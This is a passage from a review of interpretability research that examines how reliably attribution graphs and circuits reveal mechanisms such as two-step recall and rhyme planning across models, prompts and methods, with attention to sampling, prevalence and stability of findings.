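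Birardi and Paulo estimate that reading a graph by hand takes about two hours, while their pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics processor. The rules are explicit, so anyone can see why a feature received its label. Birardi and Paulo fixed the thresholds before running their 44,596 interventions, but they had tuned them on a few pilot graphs and did not test how much small changes would matter. The four roles extend those in earlier case studies, so the pipeline also starts from known patterns.

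Birardi and Paulo tested four kinds of two-step question, which is the method's main advantage over a single template. For each pair of items, they suppressed the features for the first, strengthened those for the second, and checked whether the model switched to the second item's answer. They repeated the test with random features as a control.

| Question | Items | Pairs | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
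|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 50 | 2,450 | 73% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 10 | 90 | 78% | 0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 12 | 132 | 42% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 10 | 90 | 19% | 1.1% |

The labelled features do much better than random ones in every row, so the labels capture something that affects the answer. But the success rate varies fourfold between questions that all seem to need the same two steps. It is about 70% when all the pairs are pooled, because most of them concern capitals, and 53% when each kind of question gets equal weight. A study that tested only capitals, as many do, would have overstated the success rate.

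Even these figures do not show how often the model reasons in two steps. A swap can fail because the labels are wrong, because the graph is incomplete or because the model was never likely to give the second answer, and Birardi and Paulo cannot tell which. The figures are also best-case results, because for each pair the researchers tried seven combinations of features, searched for a strength that worked and counted the pair as a success if any attempt succeeded. They also searched for the best result with random features, which makes the comparison fairer, but 73% is still not a typical success rate.

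Only the Dallas graph had human annotations to compare with. The pipeline placed 458 of its features in eight supernodes, while the human annotator had placed 21 in five. When the researchers tried to change the answer from each of the other 49 states' capitals to Austin, they succeeded 40 times with the pipeline's supernodes and 38 times with the human's. The two annotations worked about equally well, so a motif count would need a rule for deciding which version of the graph to use.

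### Grouping features across a whole dataset

In the studies described so far, the annotator works on one graph at a time, so someone still has to decide whether "Texas" in one graph and "Southern state" in another are the same step. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by grouping the model's original neurons across the whole dataset at once. The system measures which prompt words activate each neuron and which possible outputs that neuron makes more or less likely. It then groups neurons with similar profiles across the prompts, and a language model describes each group.

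This could make counting much easier, because a researcher could check how many prompts a group has a substantial effect on. The number of groups is still a matter of judgement. Arora and colleagues chose 64 for one dataset and 20 for another, and a different choice could split one motif into two or merge two into one.

The first dataset is 50 questions about state capitals from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The study also removed 12 neurons from its graphs by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, disabling a group of neurons related to Dallas and Texas reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. This is good evidence that the two-step mechanism also exists in another model, but it comes from the same family of prompts as before.

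The second dataset addresses a narrower question, using more than 150 variations on one message in which a hurried user has five pills left over and cannot remember which to take. Depending on the wording, the model gave harmful advice between 0% and 88.5% of the time. Arora and colleagues traced every variation and found a group of neurons, active on the word "pills", whose influence tended to be lower when harmful advice was more common (a correlation of −0.70). Disabling the group raised the rate of harmful advice on the original message from 28% to 88%.

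Because the researchers kept the variations on which the model behaved well, they could relate the mechanism to the behaviour. They could not have done this with only a collection of striking failures. However, the population is tiny, and the result does not show how often the same neurons matter in other medical conversations.

### The search for a count on unfiltered text

As of December 2026, no published study appears to trace every prompt in an unfiltered sample of text and report how many of the graphs contain each named motif. Several studies meet one or two of these conditions.

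*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* counts three-node patterns in 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, in nine categories from arithmetic to safety. It compares the count of each pattern with the counts in 1,000 rewired versions of the same graph. The patterns are arrangements of connections, such as a feedforward triple, so the counts don't measure how often a model plans ahead or suppresses a default. The graphs also come from a public collection in which users choose the prompts, and they range from 24 to 433 nodes.

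In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an algorithm groups prompts by the connections that matter on each one, without using task labels. This could reveal unnamed motifs. But the prompts come from mixtures of about 1,000 examples, each with equal numbers from several chosen task variants. If a mixture has five variants and the model uses a separate circuit for each, every circuit will have a frequency of 20% because of how the researchers built the mixture.

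*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) measures how often certain features recur in graphs for 100 prompts per concept. The features recur more reliably for toxicity and sentiment than for reasoning. These frequencies have a known denominator, but they are for individual features rather than motifs.

Other studies keep the model's errors in the sample. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step in a model's written reasoning, reduces it to structural measurements and trains a classifier on them to predict whether the step is correct. Nobody has to read the graphs, so unreadable ones can stay in the sample. But the measurements do not identify a mechanism that a person could name.

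*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes a system of AI agents that answers questions about a graph, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. A researcher could ask the same question about every graph in a random sample and count the answers. To interpret the count, they would need to know how often the agents report a motif that is absent or miss one that is present.

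Arora and colleagues come closest to using unfiltered text, in a preliminary experiment. They took the first 100 documents of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and cut each to 128 tokens. At every position, they measured how much each neuron contributed to the actual next token. They neither required the model to predict that token correctly nor excluded easy tokens. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position than the target.

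This figure describes where influential neurons are, which a program can measure at thousands of positions without interpreting anything. Named motifs are much more complex and need annotation, but the cost of annotation is no longer the main obstacle, since Patel and colleagues' pipeline could process 1,000 dense graphs for about $600. The arithmetic experiment suggests that accuracy is the harder problem, because the same pipeline could return a frequency close to zero for a mechanism that the model uses all the time.

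## One motif tested more widely: planning a rhyme

Researchers have tested the well-known rhyme-planning motif on far more prompts and models than the original study did. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. At least six later papers tested other models for similar behaviour and reached conflicting conclusions about how widespread it is.

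### The "rabbit" couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back through the graph. Features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. Those features had positive edges to "say rabbit" features just before the final word.

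The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at one position at a time, and it affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. They also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line and found that the "rabbit" features helped produce it by promoting features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison.

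This last result is the best reason to describe the behaviour as planning, because the chosen word also shaped the words that led up to it. A model could instead represent the sound it needs without using that information until the final word.

Lindsey and colleagues also took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends with "like a timid hare", so either they counted near misses as successes or the list includes a failure. The test shows that the model will follow an injected plan in many poems, but not how often it plans on its own.

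On that question, they report finding planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the planned words or that the model may not always plan. The true share of poems with planning could therefore be anywhere from about half, if the transcoder missed nothing, to all of them, if missing features explain the rest. They do not say how many poems they investigated, so sampling error could widen this range considerably.

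Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text and could help decide between the two explanations. On a simple couplet, it shows the newer Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end with "rabbit". This is useful support from a different technique, but it is another success on what looks like the same famous rhyme. Testing the method on the poems in which the transcoder found no planned word would be more informative.

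### Two criteria, applied to code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea of planning into two criteria that researchers can check in any model:

- **Future-token encoding:** an active feature promotes a token that the model will produce later.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing that feature changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later one from the output.

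A feature that meets only the first criterion, and matters only just before the later token appears, counts as improvisation.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had extra training to follow requests. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature met both criteria at any point in it. The researchers inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand and found one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the final word, so their working hypothesis is that the model improvised. Different models can evidently use different mechanisms to produce a successful rhyme from the same prompt.

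The researchers then took a set of basic programming problems, kept those that the instruction-tuned model solved, and analysed the first 60. In one, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for the "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma eight tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the "1".

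The method labelled 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, leaving 36 with neither label. Nainani and colleagues exclude "can't say" cases from their figures, meaning those where the later token already appears in the prompt or where suppressing a feature makes the output nonsensical. Planning accounts for 22% of all tasks, or 54% of the labelled ones. If the model planned on every unlabelled task, planning would account for 82% of all tasks.

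Keeping only solved tasks could raise or lower the figure. The base model, which was not instruction-tuned, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If tasks that call for planning are also harder for the instruction-tuned model, the filter removed more of them. Planning can also cause failures, which a sample of solved tasks leaves out. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the base model planned towards a correct formula and an incorrect one at the same time, then wrote the incorrect one. Suppressing the incorrect plan fixed the answer.

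It is also unclear what counts as one instance of planning. Gemma-2-2B sometimes switched between planning and improvisation from one token to the next, and the tetrahedral problem had both a clear case of planning and a "can't say" case at different tokens. Longer programs offer more chances to find a plan, so counting tasks could give very different results from counting tokens.

### Planning a sound or planning a word

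*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models, many more than the previous study, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It used 1,050 first lines, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and divided equally among ten rhyme sounds. The method, called steering, needs no transcoder. It averages the model's internal activity over lines that end in one sound, subtracts the average for another sound, and adds the difference to the model's activity at a single token.

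Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. In most of them, the steered model produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning "a universal mechanism" that is present in models with 1 billion or more parameters.

The change in rhyme is weak evidence of a plan, though. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so if steering makes the model treat "sick" as "pain", the model will rhyme with "pain" whether it chooses the rhyme early or at the last moment.

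Their better evidence comes from a regeneration test. After a model had written a second line to rhyme with the first, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model finish what was left. For example, they checked whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would still write "trick". Every model returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the middle of the line had made that sound more likely.

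However, planning a rhyme sound is less specific than planning a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards either "light" or "night" on one test line, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models. The "rabbit" case involved specific words, so evidence that planning for rhyme sounds is universal does not show that the original motif is universal.

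In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) returned to attribution graphs to study five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To count as planning, a stored word or sound must cause the later output and also change the words in between. The models met this standard most clearly on a very short task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" active before it wrote "an". When the researchers switched such features off, the model chose "an" less reliably. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had weaker versions of the mechanism.

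For poetry, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger model write 985 first lines on 43 topics. For each model studied, they traced up to 100 couplets, all of which the model had completed with a rhyme. In the typical graph from the larger models, the model writes most of the second line, detects that the line is about to end, and then takes the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, rather than planning the rhyme in advance.

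They tested this by steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line. In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new sound about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. Steering also changed the words in between, but they did not set up the new rhyme. With steering on, the model was no more likely to reach the new sound from the steered line than from the original one. Features for a specific upcoming word appeared before some short phrases, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

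Both teams tested Qwen3 models, but Maar and colleagues found that the lines lead up to the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this. Their different interventions may be part of the reason. Maar and colleagues shift the model's entire activity at a token, whereas Hanna and Ameisen change only the features that match their definition of a rhyme feature, a definition they acknowledge misses many. Their regeneration tests also differ. One measures whether a line favours its rhyme more than chance, and the other measures whether a steered line favours the new rhyme more than the original line does, so a slight preference could pass the first test and fail the second.

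### Present at the line break, but rarely used there

In the original case, the model stored the plan at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether 14 other models store a rhyme there and whether they use it, and found that the answers to the two questions differed. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had up to 70 billion parameters.

To test whether a model stores the coming rhyme word, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict it from the model's activity. In the larger models, the classifiers were much more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the new line. The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information by running pairs of prompts whose first lines ended differently, for instance in "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at the line break from one run into the other and checked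 whether the rhyme changed to match.

Copying at the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. At the most effective layer, 63% of the completed lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). In every other model, copying at the line break had little or no effect, while copying at the last word generally worked, except in the smallest Qwen3 models. A classifier can therefore detect a rhyme at a position where the model doesn't use it.

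The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui calculated the interval by resampling the pairs instead of the 100 completions, so it accounts for the similarity between completions of the same prompt. Five pairs are still very few, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates the peak. But when they checked by steering on a larger set of prompts, they got 85% to 95% for the same model and again almost nothing at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, so the contrast between the models is much better supported than the exact figure.

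Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, a model Ma and Rui did not test. Neither model relies on the line break alone. Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to either the last word or the line break, and it failed only when they blocked both.

In the most recent study, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the original intervention in four small open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He had three of them write a whole line while he steered at the line break before it. In the clearest case, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The intervention strongly affected the next word but left the rhyme unchanged.

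This experiment produced 8,640 lines, but from at most a dozen prompts, because such small models rhyme reliably only on a few carefully prepared poems. Jacopin also selected features that directly promote rhyme words, an approach that could miss a plan stored in another form. He therefore ran another test without features, copying the full activity at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-2-2B, 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the intervention. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the test was sensitive enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines.

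Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), presented a similar experiment on two small models as a replication of the original. As in the original, the intervention worked at only one position. The later paper points out that this position was the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, where even a model without a plan would respond. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was far smaller. Jacopin no longer regards the result as evidence of planning, but a count of successful replications made in the spring of 2026 would have included it.

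### Four differences between the studies

The studies seem to contradict one another mainly because they count different things as planning. The table lists the poetry results from the loosest test to the strictest.

| Test | Models that pass | Models that fail or show little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the last word of the first line changes the rhyme | All 23 open models tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | None |
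| A classifier predicts the rhyme better at the line break than at the next word | All sizes of Gemma-3, and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models | Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8 billion parameters |
| Changing the activity at the line break changes the rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B | Smaller Gemma-3 models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3 up to 32 billion, Llama-3 up to 70 billion |
| A specific word injected at the line break ends the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku, and partly Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-2-9B (weak effect), and the three small models that wrote whole lines |

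A reader could cite a real experiment to report either that every model plans or that hardly any do. The original claim is stricter still, because it also requires the planned word to influence the middle of the line.

Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters fails the third test, while Gemma-2 with 9 billion passes it, so size alone cannot explain the results. Gemma also treats the comma and the line break as two tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them into one, so "the line break" is not quite the same position in each model.

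The prompts changed as well. The original study used English couplets that the researchers chose or sampled from an unspecified source, and the larger studies used first lines written by language models. Ma and Rui's five pairs supply the first three words of the second line, which leaves the model less of the line to plan. Most of the studies also depend on the model being able to rhyme, because the researchers either kept only successful couplets or chose prompts that work.

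The choice of injected feature can change the result of a steering experiment even when the model and prompt stay the same. Jacopin steered Qwen3-0.6B with the same transcoder and poem but injected a different feature for the same target word. The largest increase in that word's probability went from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold, although its probability was still under 1%. Lindsey and colleagues did not publish their steering strength, which can also change the result, so other researchers had to guess it. Circuits for other tasks also vary with the prompt and the method.

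### How common planning is

No study reports how often models plan in ordinary text. The best available figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is that planning was found in about half of an unknown number of poems. Poems are a small part of what people ask a model to write, and they are an obvious place to look for planning because the end of a line has to meet a known condition.

Most of the percentages in the follow-up studies measure how often an intervention succeeds, so they do not show how often a model uses the motif. If copying activity at the line break changes the rhyme in 63% of attempts, the model might use the line break on 63% of prompts, or it might use it on all of them while some information reaches the rhyme by another route. Maar and colleagues think some information does take another route in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

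Ma and Rui ran one test on randomly sampled text. They trained classifiers on passages from the Pile to predict the token eight positions ahead, about the distance from the line break to the rhyme in their couplets. In all three models they tried, the classifiers did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. So these models probably do not keep track of distant words all the time. But the result is an average over thousands of positions, so it would barely change if a model planned at one position in a hundred.

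In every open model that researchers have steered at the end of the first line, information about the required rhyme is available there. Far fewer of the tested models use the line break to carry that information, and planning for a specific word several tokens ahead is even rarer in the Qwen3 couplets. Outside poetry, Gemma-2-2B planned on at least 13 of 60 programming tasks that it solved, by the criteria of Nainani and colleagues. None of these results can be assumed to hold for another model or another kind of text.

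The "rabbit" case is still an existence proof for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the follow-up studies tested other models. Jacopin therefore calls his result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". Two teams using different methods found that Gemma-3-27B also carries a rhyme through the line break, which makes the original finding more plausible. Maar and colleagues point out that the original study did not analyse the activity on the last word of the first line, so some information about the rhyme may bypass the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku as well. Only Anthropic can check this, because the model's internals are not public.

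## How much circuits change with the prompts and the method

The studies of rhyme planning used different models, prompts and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference produced which result. Other researchers have varied one thing at a time, though mostly with circuits that are not attribution graphs. Each of these circuits is the subset of a model's parts that an algorithm ranks as most important for a behaviour, usually after averaging over many prompts for one task. Nobody has to interpret these circuits by hand, so researchers can repeat the analysis thousands of times and measure how much the result changes.

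### Reuse across prompts and tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much of a circuit recurs from one prompt to the next. They tested five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, using 1,000 prompts per task to find the circuits and another 200 to test them. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, picking the right name to complete a sentence, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

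Their main method was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It pairs each prompt with a "corrupted" version that has a different answer, then estimates how much the output would change if one part of the model behaved as it does on the corrupted version. For each prompt, they kept the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit, S, consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these individual circuits. The reuse measure is the average, over all prompts, of

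reuse on prompt i = (number of parts in both S and Cᵢ) / (number of parts in Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i. If a prompt's circuit has 20 parts and 18 of them belong to S, its reuse is 90%. Picking a random 10% of parts for each prompt would give a reuse of about zero, because hardly any part would turn up in half of the circuits.

They did this first for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), with 234 to 1,188 per model, and then for the 229,000 to 350,000 individual MLP neurons. They also repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which calculates importance by different rules. To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they disabled it and measured the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is this drop minus the average drop from disabling the circuits of the other five tasks.

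| Unit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Most of a prompt's component circuit recurs on other prompts, but it barely distinguishes one task from another. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start of the text. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two prompts can both depend on it for unrelated reasons. Much of the agreement may come from general-purpose parts, so a researcher who saw only the 88.6% figure could easily overestimate how consistently the model solves each task.

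By contrast, few neurons recur, but those that do usually matter for their own task. Measured reuse also depends on how strictly one defines recurrence. If a component has to appear in every individual circuit instead of half, average reuse under EAP-IG falls to 38.5%. For neurons, reuse is already close to zero when the requirement is 85% of the circuits.

The choice of method made a large difference. The Jaccard index, the usual measure of overlap between two circuits, is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from two different tasks.

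Li and Subramani also ran a smaller test on features, a setting closer to attribution graphs. The features came from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, not from cross-layer transcoders, so the result may not hold exactly for attribution graphs. Reuse averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Features were about as specific to their tasks as neurons were.

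The name task shows why researchers need to test whether a recurring feature affects the answer. Given "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", the model should answer "Frodo". At least half of the prompts for this task shared 256 features, but disabling all of them left accuracy at 100%. Disabling the top 10% of features for each prompt instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 160,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

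For motifs, the unit is usually a supernode. A supernode called "a person's name" would recur on almost every prompt of this kind but, like an MLP block, would explain little. One for a particular name in a particular role might hardly recur at all. A recurrence rate therefore means little unless it is compared with how often the same supernode appears on prompts where the motif isn't needed.

### New samples of the same prompts

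In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much EAP-IG circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: the name task, choosing a singular or plural verb, and completing a range of years with a later year. They made 100 new datasets from each original dataset by sampling its prompts at random with replacement, so each new dataset left out more than a third of the prompts and repeated others. They then found a circuit for each new dataset. The average overlap between these circuits was 0.561.

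Circuits from freshly generated datasets had an average overlap of 0.790, and circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average of 0.799. These averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb task. The difference therefore may not mean that paraphrasing changes circuits less than generating a new dataset does, which would be surprising.

Some of the instability is in the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the researchers calculated the exact effect of each edge on each prompt, without the approximations that make the method fast. Across prompts for one task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With a simpler approximation than EAP-IG, it often exceeded the mean. This gives a rough idea of how many prompts an average needs. To bring the average within 10% of its true value 95% of the time, the required number is

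n = (1.96 × standard deviation / mean / 0.1)²

which is about 96 independent prompts when the standard deviation is half the mean, and 384 when the two are equal. Near-identical prompts count for less, because of the design effect.

Circuits also change with the method's settings. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the task about years in the instruction-tuned Llama model. One produced a circuit of 10 edges that shared only three edges with the most typical circuit, which had 28 (an overlap of 0.086).

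They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Reporting average overlap would clearly improve on current practice, but a fixed threshold is too strict for small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, and would fail.

Better methods can remove part of the variation. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps and averages the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a component. It then multiplies this average by the total change in the component's activity. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activity during that step.

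Suppose a component's activity stays at 0 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 1, and rises by 10 in the second, when the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, giving a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5. The new method gives it 0, which is correct, because the activity changed only when it had no effect on the output. On four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from the new method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

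### New wording

Despite the better scores, circuits still differed between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups according to the template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no overlap between them.

In one case, a circuit had the opposite of its intended effect on another prompt. The researchers took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the correct verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong form. When only the first prompt's circuit could respond to the new prompt, the wrong form received 22 points more than the correct one.

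The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it "impossible" to find one circuit that covers every wording of a task. The full paper's abstract says only that this "may be challenging", although the paper's conclusion again suggests it is impossible. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments cover a few simple tasks, mostly in small models.

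These results seem to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, possibly because Méloux and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset before comparing circuits, whereas Wu and colleagues compared individual prompts with different grammar. The overlap also depends on which words change. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examines models that rate pieces of text, rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as resampling the data did. Renaming the labels for the parts of the input reduced the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points, in the worst case to roughly the level expected for two different tasks.

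In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, each variant of a task had its own circuit, based on 600 prompts, and that circuit often failed on another variant. But some parts of a circuit can stay the same when the prompts change. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that state a task with prompts that only give examples of it. Some attention heads are used for both kinds of prompt and produce the same output in each, while unrelated tasks often use different heads.

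Researchers therefore need many templates as well as many prompts. If a model uses a certain circuit on a fifth of the templates for a task, a random sample of five templates has a 33% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to below 5% requires 14 templates.

Different parts of a model can do the same job on different prompts, so an annotator might rightly count two graphs as instances of one motif even when their circuits overlap little. An intervention designed for one of the prompts could still fail on the other.

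### Variation from prompt to prompt

A circuit that works well on average can appear to fail badly on individual prompts. Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, the effect it produces divided by the effect the full model produces. Wu and colleagues report how far this ratio is from 1. For one prompt in the verb task, the distance was about 20, while most prompts with the same template had low values.

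They argue that this variation is mostly harmless, because the largest values occur where the full model's own effect is close to zero. If the full model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, the ratio is 0.1 away from 1. If the effects are 0.005 and 0.055, they still differ by 0.05, but the ratio is 11, which is 10 away from 1. The difference between the effects tended to be smaller on the prompts with the worst ratios.

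Other differences between prompts are real, and an average can hide them. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal online note, gives an example from the name task. In half of the usual prompts the correct name comes second, as in the sentence about Bilbo and Frodo, and in the other half it comes first. A feature that seemed important for the task as a whole turned out to be involved only when the correct name came second. With invented numbers, the effect of disabling such a feature might look like this:

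| Position of the correct name | Number of prompts | Average fall in the model's score for that name |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 50 | 2 |
| First | 50 | 0 |
| All prompts | 100 | 1 |

A paper that reported only the last row would seem to show that the model uses the feature for this task, although on half of the prompts it does not. An average fall of 1 could also come from a fall of 1 on every prompt, or from a fall of 10 on a tenth of them and none on the rest, so the average does not show whether the prevalence is 50%, 100% or 10%.

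*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* confirms that this division matters, because its circuits for individual prompts form separate clusters for the two name orders. When the correct name comes second, four attention heads mark it as the second item in a parallel pair.

The note also describes attempts to steer a model's answers to questions about gun rights. The average effect grew smoothly with the strength of the intervention, but the intervention pushed the answer the wrong way on a significant fraction of the questions. The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the average. The variance helps, but it would not identify the subgroup in the table, because a feature with a noisy effect on every prompt could have the same average and variance. Plotting the effect for each prompt would be more informative. The note warns against testing one possible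 subgroup after another, since some will look different by chance.

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it does not average subgroups together. But researchers can still hide differences between subgroups if they pool interventions from many graphs and report only the average effect.

### Stability of attribution graphs

Two studies tested attribution graphs more directly. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word to the end of questions from three standard benchmarks. The word was polite (such as "please"), random (such as "banana") or insulting (such as "idiot"). Random words reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.7% when it had to answer with a single token. When models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

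They then traced graphs in Gemma-2-2B and two other small models. They compared the quarter of nodes whose activity varied least across the added words ("core" nodes) with the quarter whose activity varied most ("variant" nodes). On elementary science questions, adding a random word raised the average activity of variant nodes by 155% and their influence on the answer by 55%. The activity of core nodes fell by 32%, which was not statistically significant.

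The rise in activity is weak evidence that the model changed its method, because the researchers chose the variant nodes for their sensitivity to the same added words. Many of these nodes may just represent the added word, and the most active features included ones for "banana" and "please". The change in influence is better evidence, because they did not use influence to select the nodes. But this change was less consistent on one of the other benchmarks, where random words reduced the influence of variant nodes. The study shows that one irrelevant word can noticeably alter a graph, but it does not show whether an annotator would find a different motif in it.

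*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) offers the best evidence so far that graphs for different prompts have a common core. Its graphs trace back from the score of a linear probe rather than from an output token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's internal activity, and the four concepts here are toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

Two graphs for the same prompt can show different mechanisms because they have different targets. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, disabling the features found only in the probe's graph cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Disabling the features found only in the ordinary graph changed the next token every time but hardly affected the score.

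The researchers looked for a core set of features that recurred across prompts. They selected the features that best predicted each probe's score and checked how often those features appeared in the graphs for 100 prompts per concept. The selected features appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. The rest of the graph varied much more from prompt to prompt.

How much this seemingly large ratio means depends on how rare a random feature is. If a random feature appeared in 4% of graphs, the selected ones would appear in 24% to 84%. The comparison also favours the selected features, because a feature that appears in only two or three graphs could hardly predict the score across all 100. A fairer test would select the features on one set of prompts, count them on another, and compare them with features that are equally common in general text.

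It is also unclear how much of the core represents the concepts themselves. The leading features for toxicity respond to slurs and insults, which fit the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appears in 87 of 100 cases but is about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects the type of text. A feature that appears in 71 of the reasoning graphs responds to choices such as "formal or casual", which may reflect how that dataset's questions are worded. One important feature for truthfulness responds to place names, possibly because the dataset includes false statements about capitals.

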